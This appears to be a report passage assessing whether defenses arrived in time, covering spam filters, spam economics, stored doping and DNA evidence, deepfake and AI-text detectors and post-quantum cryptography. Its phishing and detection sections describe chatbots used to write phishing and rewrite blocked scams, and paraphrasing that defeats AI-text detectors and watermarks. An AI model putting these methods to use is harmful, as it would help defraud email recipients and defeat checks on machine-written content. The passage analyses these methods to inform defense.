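Filters improved partly because many people moved to a few large webmail services. Smart Data Collective argued in 2009 that a service such as Gmail has far more mail to learn from than a single company's mail server, and can detect when thousands of its users receive nearly the same message at once. Gmail now has roughly 1.8 billion users, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)*.

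Large providers also needed to know where a message really came from, because the original email system lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now address this:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the list.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to each message. The receiving server checks it with a public key that the domain's owner has published.
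- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. It also lets the owner tell other servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Microsoft backed Sender ID, a system related to SPF. In the summer of 2004 an international working group was close to agreeing on a standard based on Sender ID, but Microsoft revealed that it had applied for a patent, and the group broke up in September. Two years after the Davos speech, neither Sender ID nor Yahoo's rival system had wide support.

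Authentication shows which domain sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest. Spammers registered their own domains and authenticated their spam correctly. The checks are still useful because they let providers track each domain's behavior and make it harder for criminals to use a bank's exact address. Many use a similar address instead. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes attacks on hospitals from domains that added "-insurance" or "-med" to the name of a real organization.

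In February 2024, nearly 20 years after the working group collapsed, Google began requiring anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail to use all three standards. As with SHA-1 certificates, deployment sped up once a company that everyone depended on could refuse those who didn't comply.

### How spammers made money

Graham had hoped that good filters would make spam unprofitable, so that people would stop sending it. Two studies help explain why they didn't.

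Kanich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, took over part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and redirected the links in its spam to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. About 350 million messages produced 28 attempts to buy something. At roughly $100 a sale, those purchases would have brought in less than a thousandth of a cent per message. Sending the messages from hijacked computers cost almost nothing, but even a tiny charge for each one would have made the campaign unprofitable.

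In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled several large networks of this kind. Spam fell sharply around the world within hours. Prince reports that it was back to about 80% of its earlier level by late January 2009 because the spammers had found other hosts.

For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments, looking for a part of the business that would be harder to replace. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, software and imitation luxury goods in the study. A spammer can register a new domain in minutes but needs much longer to find another bank willing to process the payments, so pressure on those banks could do more lasting damage than shutting down servers.

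### AI-written phishing

Graham's method works because most spam is advertising and most people's ordinary mail isn't. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, are harder to filter because they imitate ordinary mail. A criminal used to need some time to write one tailored to its recipient, but a language model can write thousands cheaply.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which model-written phishing that appeared to come from inside the university worked as well as messages by communications professionals. Emails tailored to one person are harder to test, because trying them on their targets would raise serious ethical concerns. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of volunteers instead rated how suspicious model-written emails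 seemed, and another group rated real phishing emails. The ratings don't measure how many of the intended targets would have fallen for the model-written emails.

Criminals have also automated their attempts to get past spam filters. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a kit that tests messages against spam filters and rewrites any that are blocked.

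Defenders use language models too. In December 2024 Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reported that a language model trained on spam and phishing was blocking 20% more spam than before. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. This drop is encouraging, but people also report fewer scams when the scams are harder to recognize. Some protections don't depend on how convincing the email is, such as a password manager that won't fill in a bank password on an imitation of the bank's site.

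### Was spam solved?

Gates was badly wrong if judged by the volume of spam. The figures below come from companies that each saw a different part of the world's email, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Period | Spam as a share of email | Counted or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | about 60% | Brightmail |
| 2004 average | 77% | MX Logic |
| 2005 average | 68% | MX Logic |
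| Late 2006 | over 90% | IronPort |
| Early 2010 | about 90% | SC Magazine |
| 2025 | 45% | Kaspersky |

The share of email that is spam has halved since 2010, perhaps partly because spammers have moved to social networks and messaging apps. But Kaspersky (2026) still counted almost half of all email as spam, so on this reading the promised defense never arrived.

Inboxes improved much sooner. In early 2006 Jonathan Penn of the research firm Forrester said that spam was "largely solved" for users, though not for the internet providers that still paid to receive and reject it (Arnfield, *Was Bill Gates Death-of-Spam Prediction Premature?*). Others disagreed. In a discussion under Slashdot's *Has Microsoft 'Solved' Spam?* (2006), one business owner complained about losing sales because Hotmail's filter kept hiding replies to customers' questions.

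By 2015, less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, according to *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (Van Allen, 2015). Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* now says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware combined, and stops nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If both figures are right, at most about 14 million spam emails a day get through, or one per user every four months. These are Google's own numbers, and they may leave out spam that the filter failed to recognize.

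The defense scores *partly in time* when judged by what reaches the inbox. Good filters were available by Gates's deadline, before most of the spam of the past two decades was sent, but many people didn't have one until years later. The average amount of spam that gets through is also a poor guide to harm, because one convincing phishing message can do more harm than thousands of advertisements.

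Critics accused Microsoft of changing the meaning of "solved" after the deadline passed, which is only half fair. Within days of the speech, a company spokesman had already said that spam would fall to a "very manageable level" (Mara, 2004, *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*). But all three of Gates's mechanisms were meant to stop people from sending spam, whereas filters only hide it.

A forecaster can prevent this kind of argument by choosing a measure in advance. Laurie and Clayton did this in 2004 by setting a target of one spam message for every hundred legitimate ones. Gmail had met that target by 2015. If Gates had named the same target for the average inbox, along with a limit on how much legitimate mail the filters could lose, anyone could have checked the result in January 2006.

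## Forensics: samples kept for better tests and detectors of forged media, 2004 to 2026

An anti-doping laboratory can freeze an athlete's urine and test it again years later, once chemists have a better method, whereas a spam filter has to judge a message within seconds. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored samples for this purpose since the 2004 Athens Games, and police forces have solved old murders with evidence they kept. Counting on better detectors for fake photographs, videos and text is riskier, because the detectors have to keep up with the programs that make the fakes.

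### Olympic doping samples

Doping tests look for a drug or its metabolites, the substances the body turns it into. Many steroid metabolites leave the urine fairly soon, so an athlete could train on steroids, stop in time and pass a test at the Games. Chemists later learned to detect "long-term metabolites", which stay in the urine longer. The London laboratory did not have this test in 2012, but the frozen samples still contained the metabolites.

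The IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme* gives the storage period as eight years, raised to ten after the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro. Storage is limited because sports authorities can't legally punish a violation after that.

In the table below, the figures for violations found during each Games come from the IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2019). The other figures come from the IOC (2017) and from *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) by the International Testing Agency, an independent body that took over the retesting in 2018.

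| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during the Games | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Violations found during the Games | 7 | 9 |
| Samples retested | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found on retesting | 65 | 73 |

About nine in ten of these violations came to light only on retesting. The true share is probably a little lower, because the counts for the Games themselves leave out cases that other sports bodies handled. The 65 findings from 1,053 Beijing retests also don't show that 6% of all athletes there were doping, because the IOC chose samples from the sports and countries it suspected most.

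In October 2008, days after retests had exposed riders in the Tour de France, *Le CIO va tester à nouveau les échantillons de Pékin* (Grohmann, 2008) reported that the IOC would retest Beijing samples for CERA, a new form of the blood-boosting hormone EPO. Five athletes lost their Beijing results in 2009 after this first round of retests, including Rashid Ramzi, who had won the 1,500 meters. The other 60 cases came from a larger round that the IOC carried out shortly before the eight years ended.

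The IOC waited that long partly on purpose, because a stored sample contains a limited amount of urine and every test uses some of it. Unless it had a particular reason to suspect somebody, it preferred to hold samples until a new test appeared or the deadline approached. The delay hurt honest athletes. After the London retests, the IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46, but the new medalists had missed the ceremony years earlier, and probably some prize money and sponsorship too.

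Retesting has found much less since. The International Testing Agency (2026) reported in January that the Rio retests were nearly complete, with ten positive findings, and it added one more in March. One of the ten was from Soslan Daurov, a Belarusian wrestler who finished 15th. A court disqualified him in September 2026, ten years after the competition.

Dopinglist's *Re-analysis program for the Olympic Games Rio 2016 is launched* suggests why re-analysis of the Rio samples found so few cases. The Rio laboratory already had the long-term metabolite test during the Games, so it could immediately detect the kind of steroid use that the London laboratory had missed. Sports federations had also kept most Russian track athletes and all Russian weightlifters out of Rio, and Russia accounted for 21 of the 73 London cases. Storing samples helps most when tests improve greatly soon afterward, and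 nobody can control when that happens.

Officials also hope that storage deters doping. Benjamin Cohen, the agency's director general, said in 2022 that "cheaters should never feel safe". The London figures give limited support to this hope. Athletes who competed in London had already seen an Olympic champion lose a gold medal to a retest, and at least 73 of them doped anyway. They may have thought the risk was small, since the IOC had caught only five people through retests by then.

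Olympic retesting counts as *partly in time*. A better test arrived while the samples were still usable and the penalties still mattered, but honest athletes had waited most of a decade to be vindicated.

### A skirt from 1967

In June 1967 a neighbor found Louisa Dunne, 75, raped and strangled in her home in Bristol, England. Detectives took palm prints from more than 19,000 men to compare with a print on a window, but the killer lived outside the area they covered. Avon and Somerset Police's *Man, 92, found guilty of 1967 rape and murder* (2025) reports that the force kept 20 boxes of material, including the skirt Dunne had been wearing. In May 2024 police sent the skirt to a laboratory, which obtained a full DNA profile. The profile matched Ryland Headley, and a jury convicted him in June 2025, when he was 92.

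The Crown Prosecution Service's *92-year-old man jailed for life for 1967 cold case murder* says that the DNA matched samples taken after Headley's arrest for two rapes in 1977. The police say that Headley's profile entered the national database in 2012, after an unrelated arrest. The police version is more likely, because DNA profiling did not exist in 1977. If it is right, the authorities had both the skirt and Headley's profile for 12 years before anyone matched them. Ball (2025), in *DNA in cold cases*, credits a sensitive method called DNA-17, which English laboratories adopted in 2014, so an attempt before then might have failed. Even so, the skirt stayed in storage for about ten years after the method became available.

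The late conviction still mattered to Dunne's family, and it shows that a murderer can't count on outlasting an investigation. But it came too late to protect the two elderly women whom Headley raped in 1977. By the time of the trial, all but one of the witnesses had died, so prosecutors had to read out their old statements.

Stored evidence can also free people. Ball contrasts the Dunne case with that of Peter Sullivan, who spent 38 years in prison for a 1986 murder. New DNA tests on preserved samples led the Court of Appeal to quash his conviction in May 2025.

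These cases worked because the people being tested could not alter evidence that had already been collected. Dopers change their drugs when they hear of a new test, but they can't change the urine they gave in 2012. A few proposals for supervising AI systems rely on the same advantage by keeping logs of the systems' actions for later review. The samples also have to survive, someone has to examine them again, and the answer must still be useful when it comes. A late answer is still very useful in a murder case, but it helps little once a forged video has changed an election.

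The police kept the skirt, but the Dunne case has no score because nobody in 1967 could have been counting on DNA profiling.

### Hair comparison, a test that courts trusted too early

Keeping evidence for a future test helps only if that test is better. For decades American courts accepted microscopic hair comparison, which nobody had properly validated. An examiner compared the pigment, scales and inner structure of a hair from a crime scene with those of a hair from a suspect. At best this could show that the suspect was one of many people who might have left the hair. No one knew how many, because no one had measured how often hairs from different people look alike.

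The FBI started using the method in the 1950s. In 2015 it published the first results of a review of its examiners' testimony, carried out with the US Justice Department and two groups that represent defendants' interests, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The joint release, NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), covers 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony had helped the prosecution:

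- Examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials, or 96%.
- At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and 33 of those trials contained errors. Nine of the defendants had been executed by 2015, and five had died of other causes on death row.
- Of the 28 examiners whose work the FBI reviewed, 26 had made errors in testimony or in laboratory reports.

An "error" here means that the examiner overstated what the comparison could prove, not that the hair came from somebody else or that the defendant was innocent. But the Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* cites a count of at least 129 people wrongly convicted partly on hair evidence, 15 of whom had been sentenced to death. It also reports that the FBI later found errors in 93% of 484 cases, so the first results were not a fluke.

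One of its examples is Gary Nelson, who spent 11 years on Georgia's death row. The director of a state crime laboratory told the jury that a hair from the victim's body could have come from only about 120 people in the county, including Nelson, but the director had never examined the hair. The FBI had examined it and reported that it was unsuitable for comparison, but prosecutors withheld the report.

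Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, used mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, to check microscopic comparisons of hairs from FBI cases of 1996 to 2000. Examiners had linked 80 hairs to a particular person, and DNA ruled out nine of those links, or 11%. The true error rate may be higher, because two unrelated people can share the same mitochondrial type, and DNA would then miss the mistake. Houck and Budowle took the results as evidence that the microscope was useful, particularly in combination with DNA. That is defensible for choosing which hairs to send to a laboratory, but an 11% error rate is much too high for evidence that may help to send someone to death row.

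Hair comparison also has no score. It wasn't a bet on a future defense, because courts believed they already had a working test. It is still a reason for caution about defense dates, because in 1980 nearly every expert witness would have confidently told a planner that forensic science could identify a person from a hair. DNA testing exposed the mistake only because it checked the same hairs independently.

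### Detectors of fake images and video

People have forged photographs since photography began, but until recently only a film studio could make a convincing fake video. In late 2017 people began sharing "deepfakes", videos in which a neural network had put one person's face on another's body. DARPA had started a program called MediFor (Media Forensics) in 2016. Its researchers wrote software that checked for inconsistent noise in the pixels, shadows that fell the wrong way, and contradictions with known facts, such as sunshine in a picture supposedly taken on a rainy day.

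A successor program, SemaFor (Semantic Forensics), focused on mistakes of meaning. DARPA's standard example was a computer-generated face with mismatched earrings. The approach was sensible, since a detector needs to find only one mistake to expose a forgery. But the mistakes were specific to particular generators, and later generators stopped making them. By 2024 DARPA considered some of the tools ready for others to use, and it published a collection of them.

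Facebook and several partners tested detectors of forged video in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020. More than 2,000 people took part, and Facebook gave them over 100,000 videos of paid actors to train their detectors on. The best entries were right about 83% of the time on test videos that resembled the training videos. The final ranking used videos that the entrants had never seen, and the winner was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

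That drop is the main weakness of deepfake detectors, and it has persisted. A detector learns whatever separates the real files from the fake ones in its training set, even if the difference has nothing to do with forgery. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives the example of GenImage, a collection of millions of images in which the real and generated files also differed in compression and resolution. A detector could score well on GenImage by detecting those differences.

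*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had shared on social media in 2024. It reports each detector's AUROC (also called AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Open-source detectors' AUROC was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on the older academic datasets. A detector that starts near 1 and loses half its AUROC is left close to guessing. None of the unmodified open-source detectors scored above 0.58.

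Commercial detectors did better, and so did open-source ones after further training on recent fakes. According to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), the best commercial product classified 82% of the benchmark's images correctly, while three retrained open-source models managed 61 to 69%. The benchmark has 1,191 fake images and 759 real ones, so labeling every image fake would also be right 61% of the time. The same paper then raised a simple open-source method from 63% to 81%, which is encouraging for anyone who can't afford the commercial product but doesn't improve on its 82%.

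Forgers often don't need special techniques to evade detectors. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, built a set of more than 500,000 fake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUROC above 0.6. Ordinary JPEG compression or automatic image enhancement made the detectors perform worse. Social networks recompress most uploaded pictures, so posting a fake can remove some of the traces that detectors rely on.

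Suppose that one in a thousand images on a website is fake, and that the detector is right 82% of the time on both fake and real images. Out of a million images, it flags 820 of the 1,000 fakes and 179,820 real pictures, so only about one flagged image in 220 is fake. A newspaper that checks one suspicious video at a time has a much easier job, because it can also call the people in the video.

The field has not closed the gap this year. In July 2026, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* still described commercial systems as falling short of 90% accuracy on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, and noted that images good enough to fool people in online communities lower leading detectors' accuracy toward chance. Audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes found the same weakness. The benchmark's fakes are now two years old, so these figures may overstate how well detectors perform against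 this year's generators.

The attacks that detectors were meant to stop had arrived by early 2024 at the latest, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. This report rates the detection of fake images, video and audio as *never arrived*, because detectors help specialists but don't protect most of the people who see the fakes.

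### Detecting AI-written text

A few hundred words of text give a detector less evidence than a picture, which has pixels, shadows and camera noise to examine. OpenAI released a free classifier in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, in response to teachers who worried about cheating. By OpenAI's own figures, it recognized 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. At those rates, in a class of 100 students, 10 of whom had used ChatGPT, it would flag about three of those 10 and eight of the other 90. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

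Other detectors looked much better until somebody tried to evade them. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, took AI-written passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), had a second language model paraphrase them, and fed the result back for more rounds of paraphrasing. The detectors suffered badly:

| Type of detector | Measure | Before | After paraphrasing |
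|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark hidden in the choice of words | Share of AI text caught, with 1% false alarms | 99.3% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's older trained detector | Share of AI text caught, with 1% false alarms | 100% | 60% |
| Detector with no special training | AUROC | 0.965 | 0.252 |
| Search of a database of the model's past outputs | Accuracy | 100% | below 60% |

An AUROC of 0.252 is far worse than guessing. It means the detector usually scored the paraphrased AI text as more human than text people had written. Human raters gave 89% of the paraphrases high marks for grammar, but only about 70% high marks for keeping the original meaning. That is good enough for spam, but a student might want to check a paraphrased essay for changes in meaning before handing it in.

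### The detection bound

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. To find it, consider every property that a text could have, such as containing the word "delve" or having an even number of commas. For each property, take the difference between how often AI texts have it and how often human texts do. TV is the largest of these differences. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if some property separates them perfectly. The theorem is

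AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a fraction x of human texts. "Being flagged" is itself a property of a text, so by the definition of TV the detector can flag at most x + TV of the AI texts, and never more than all of them.
2. Plot the share of AI texts caught against x. AUROC is the area under this curve, which is where its full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from.
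3. The best possible curve rises in a straight line from TV to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 − TV. The area under that part is (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2. The curve then stays at 1 for the remaining width of TV, which adds an area of TV. The sum is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector, with unlimited computing power, would often be wrong. The first step of the proof gives a result that is more useful to a teacher. If the detector may falsely accuse only 1% of honest students, it can catch at most 21% of the AI-written essays. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

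The theorem is true, but it doesn't give a value for TV, which nobody can measure directly for real language. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve. Their evidence is a toy experiment and a rough estimate for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in which larger versions came closer to human text. This is weak evidence for a claim about today's chatbots, which companies train to be helpful and polite rather than to write like the average person. Many chatbots still have recognizable habits. The argument is stronger when an adversary deliberately trains a model to imitate a particular group of writers.

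In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but reply that a detector can look at more text. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of an AI's posts and 40% of human posts, and the two are otherwise identical, so TV is 0.2. One post is weak evidence. But if an account has 100 posts, an AI would use the phrase in about 60 of them and a human in about 40. A detector that labels the account as AI when more than 50 posts contain the phrase would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

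As long as the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is above zero, the distance between collections of n independent texts from each source approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The amount of text a detector needs is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so if better models halve TV, the detector needs about four times as much text.

Both results hold, but they apply to different problems. A social network looking for automated accounts has hundreds of posts from each one, while a teacher has a single essay whose sentences are not independent samples. The reply also assumes that everything in the collection has the same source, and an adversary can make that false by writing some of the posts by hand. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that paraphrasing can still make detection difficult.

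Text detection scores never became reliable for single documents. They were probably the wrong thing to promise teachers, who can often learn more by asking a student to explain the essay.

### Watermarks and provenance records

If AI text is too close to human text, the developer can separate the two with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's output. In one common scheme, a secret rule uses the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model favors green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a person writing 300 words would use about 150 green ones, give or take 9. A passage with 200 is almost certainly watermarked. In the theorem's terms, the watermark has raised TV close to 1.

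Paraphrasing replaces many of the green words, which is why detection fell to 9.7% in the experiment above. Forgers can also add a watermark to text the model didn't write. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times, worked out which words were green after each of 181 common words, and built a tool that helped people write text the detector mistook for the model's. Someone could use this to make an AI company look responsible for an offensive text. A serious forger can also avoid watermarks altogether by using a model that doesn't add them.

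Watermarks in images and video are generally harder to remove. Google's SynthID alters pixels in a way that people can't see and that survives ordinary compression. Google said in May 2025 that it had marked more than ten billion pieces of content, though for most of the time it had been marking them, outsiders had no easy way to check a file.

Provenance records instead help honest people prove that a file is genuine. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the image, adds a note of when and how someone made or changed it, and digitally signs the result. Anyone can later check whether the file still matches the record. AI image generators can sign their output the same way to label it as artificial.

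The signature proves only what the device recorded. In September 2025 Nikon revoked all its cameras' signing certificates after a user found a way to make a camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. The signed record is also easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't carry it and many websites strip it.

The larger problem is adoption. Leica sold the first camera with built-in records in 2023, and Google added them to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025, but most cameras and phones in use don't produce them. Platforms have also been slow to show these records to viewers. When *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial.

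A missing record is almost no evidence of forgery when few genuine photographs have one. If forgers never attach a valid record and 5% of genuine photographs have one, a missing record multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by only about 1.05. If 95% of genuine photographs had one, the odds would rise twentyfold. Early adopters therefore get little benefit until nearly everyone else joins. The same was true of websites that stopped using MD5 before browsers stopped accepting it.

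Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires companies that provide generators to add machine-readable marks to their output where technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Providers of generators already on the market got some extra months to comply. The law should make labels common on the output of large companies, which produce most AI images. It will do little about criminals, who can run a freely available model on their own computers and remove its watermark.

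Provenance also scores *never arrived* for now, but unlike reliable detection, it already exists and mainly needs to be deployed. If phone makers and social platforms adopt it widely, its score will change to *late*.

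## Replacing public-key cryptography before quantum computers arrive, 2016 to 2026

A large quantum computer could forge the signatures that cameras attach to photographs, along with nearly every other digital signature in use. Nobody has built one yet, but cryptographers have known since 1994 what it could do, and since 2016 they have been working to replace the vulnerable methods before one exists.

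### What Shor's algorithm threatens

In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Labs found a fast way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers. The main step is finding how soon a certain sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and subtracting 1 and adding 1 gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With a real RSA key, an ordinary computer would take too long to reach the first repeat, but a quantum computer could find the length of the cycle without going through it step by step.

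Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which most web connections now use because its keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength. Breaking shorter keys takes a smaller quantum computer, so elliptic-curve cryptography will probably be broken before RSA. Longer keys would help only briefly, because doubling the length of an RSA key multiplies the work of Shor's algorithm by about eight, far less than it multiplies the work of conventional factoring.

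Ciphers such as AES are much safer from quantum computers than public-key cryptography is. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, notes that even an attacker willing to run a quantum circuit for a decade would need about 2^106 gates to find a 128-bit key.

Public-key cryptography is mainly used for key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key for encrypting their messages, and for signatures, which prove who sent something. Anyone who records encrypted messages today may be able to decrypt them later, and NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, says that adversaries are collecting them for this purpose. Signatures carry less of this risk, because a signature forged in 2036 can't give anyone access to a conversation that ended in 2026.

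### NIST's competition and the lattice problem

NIST called for quantum-resistant replacements in December 2016 and posted 69 complete submissions a year later. In July 2022, after three rounds of public review, it announced its main choices, Kyber for key exchange and Dilithium for signatures. It published them as standards in August 2024 under the names ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Both rely on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. Suppose that the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and that all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17:

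1. Twice the first number plus seven times the second is 41, which leaves 7. The owner adds an error of 1 and publishes 8.
2. Four times the first number plus six times the second is 42, which leaves 8. The owner subtracts 1 and publishes 7.
3. An attacker who solves the two published equations in the usual way gets 16 and 16, which is nowhere near the secret.

With two unknowns, the attacker can try every pair. ML-KEM-768, the version most websites use, hides 768 unknowns and takes remainders after dividing by 3,329. Finding them is equivalent to finding the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions.

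If every coefficient in the equations were random, the public keys would be very large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space by building the equations from blocks of 256 numbers that repeat in a fixed pattern. An ML-KEM-768 public key is 1,184 bytes, while a key for FrodoKEM, a scheme without the pattern, is 15,632 bytes for similar strength. But attackers might be able to exploit the pattern. Kyber's designers based their security estimates on attacks that ignore it, because those were the best known.

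### Candidates that failed

In 2022, researchers broke two candidates that had done well in the competition. In February, Ward Beullens of IBM broke the smallest version of Rainbow, one of three finalists for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. In July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, a key-exchange scheme with unusually small keys, in about an hour on a single processor core. Researchers had studied the idea behind SIKE for 11 years, and NIST had advanced it to a fourth round only a few weeks earlier. Their attack relied on a theorem from 1997 that cryptographers had not thought to apply.

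*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) examined how common such failures are. Researchers publicly broke 20 of the 69 submissions that NIST had accepted as complete (29%) during the first round. The paper also cites an estimate from the AES competition that about a third of the 15 candidates were broken within a year.

Because many untested designs can be expected to fail, Bernstein also counted later failures among the 49 submissions that had survived the first round, and among those that NIST selected for the second round in January 2019. The failure rates were "strikingly high" in these groups too. The differences between the groups were statistically significant, but not in the pattern one might expect if each round of selection made the remaining candidates safer.

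In these counts, a scheme is "broken" if breaking its smallest version takes less work than finding a 128-bit AES key, which is still far beyond any computer. The smallest version of Kyber is close to that line. Its designers estimated that an attack would take 2^151 operations, against a target of 2^143, and said the estimate could be off by a factor of 2^16 in either direction. According to Bernstein, a later improvement to the attack cut the work by a factor of almost 2^10. That would leave about 2^141 operations, so the smallest version may fall slightly short of its target, although nobody could carry out that many operations.

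Anthropic's model Claude, working with a human researcher, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard. HAWK had already passed two rounds of expert review. CyberScoop reported that the symmetry halved the scheme's effective key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public in July 2026, though Anthropic had shared the attack with them in June, according to qtonicquantum, in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*.

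Some reported attacks turn out to be wrong. A draft that Simon posted on 31 July would, if correct, have undermined ML-KEM, ML-DSA and other lattice schemes against quantum computers. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry refuted it on 15 August, according to the security company Keyfactor. In April 2024, a paper by Yilei Chen had similarly alarmed cryptographers until readers found a mistake in it eight days later. A planner who changed course at every such draft would never finish migrating, but ignoring them all would have meant missing the attack on SIKE.

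Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK all failed before many people depended on them, and public competitions are meant to expose flaws that early. But some flaws take much longer to find than others, and ML-KEM is already in wide use.

### The deadline moves to 2029

For years most governments planned to finish the replacement by 2035. In a 2024 draft timetable, NIST proposed discouraging the most common RSA keys after 2030 and banning all quantum-vulnerable key exchange and signatures after 2035. In early 2026, estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need to break this cryptography fell sharply.

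A paper from Google lowered the estimated number of logical qubits and operations needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory built from many unreliable physical qubits. On a fast machine, the attack would take minutes. Soon afterward, a paper from Oratomic estimated that as few as 10,000 physical qubits would be enough on a slower machine that lets distant qubits interact, such as one using neutral atoms. Valsorda points out that breaking even one key a month could be catastrophic if the attacker chose the right key.

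*NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in March Google recommended completing the migration by 2029. Valsorda changed his mind within weeks. He had been drafting an article that advised people to deploy the new key exchange at once but take their time over signatures, and he abandoned it because he no longer believed there was time to wait.

Valsorda argues that planners, who usually ask whether a code-breaking machine will exist by 2030, should instead ask whether anyone can be sure that it won't. He doesn't claim to understand the physics in the new papers, but since several experts now treat the danger as imminent, he doesn't see how a non-expert could put the chance below 1%. He considers even a small chance unacceptable when other people's security is at stake. This argument is persuasive for software that updates itself, because switching early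 costs little, but less so for a factory that would have to replace millions of dollars' worth of working equipment.

a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* represents the skeptics. It argues that public progress does not support predictions of a code-breaking machine before 2030, or well before 2035, because existing machines are nowhere near the hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits required. Oratomic's estimate is at least ten times lower than that, but it is a calculation on paper, and no one has shown that 10,000 qubits can work together reliably enough. The skeptics are right about the machines that exist. What changed in 2026 was mainly the size of the machine an attacker would need.

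In June President Trump signed an executive order with new deadlines for US agencies. Matishak and Martin say it requires the most important systems to adopt quantum-resistant key exchange by 2030 and signatures by 2031, with everything else finished by 2035. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, instead reports that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin's account is more detailed and probably correct.

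### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four lattice cryptography papers that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the repeating pattern in schemes like ML-KEM. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers, some of whom belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts.

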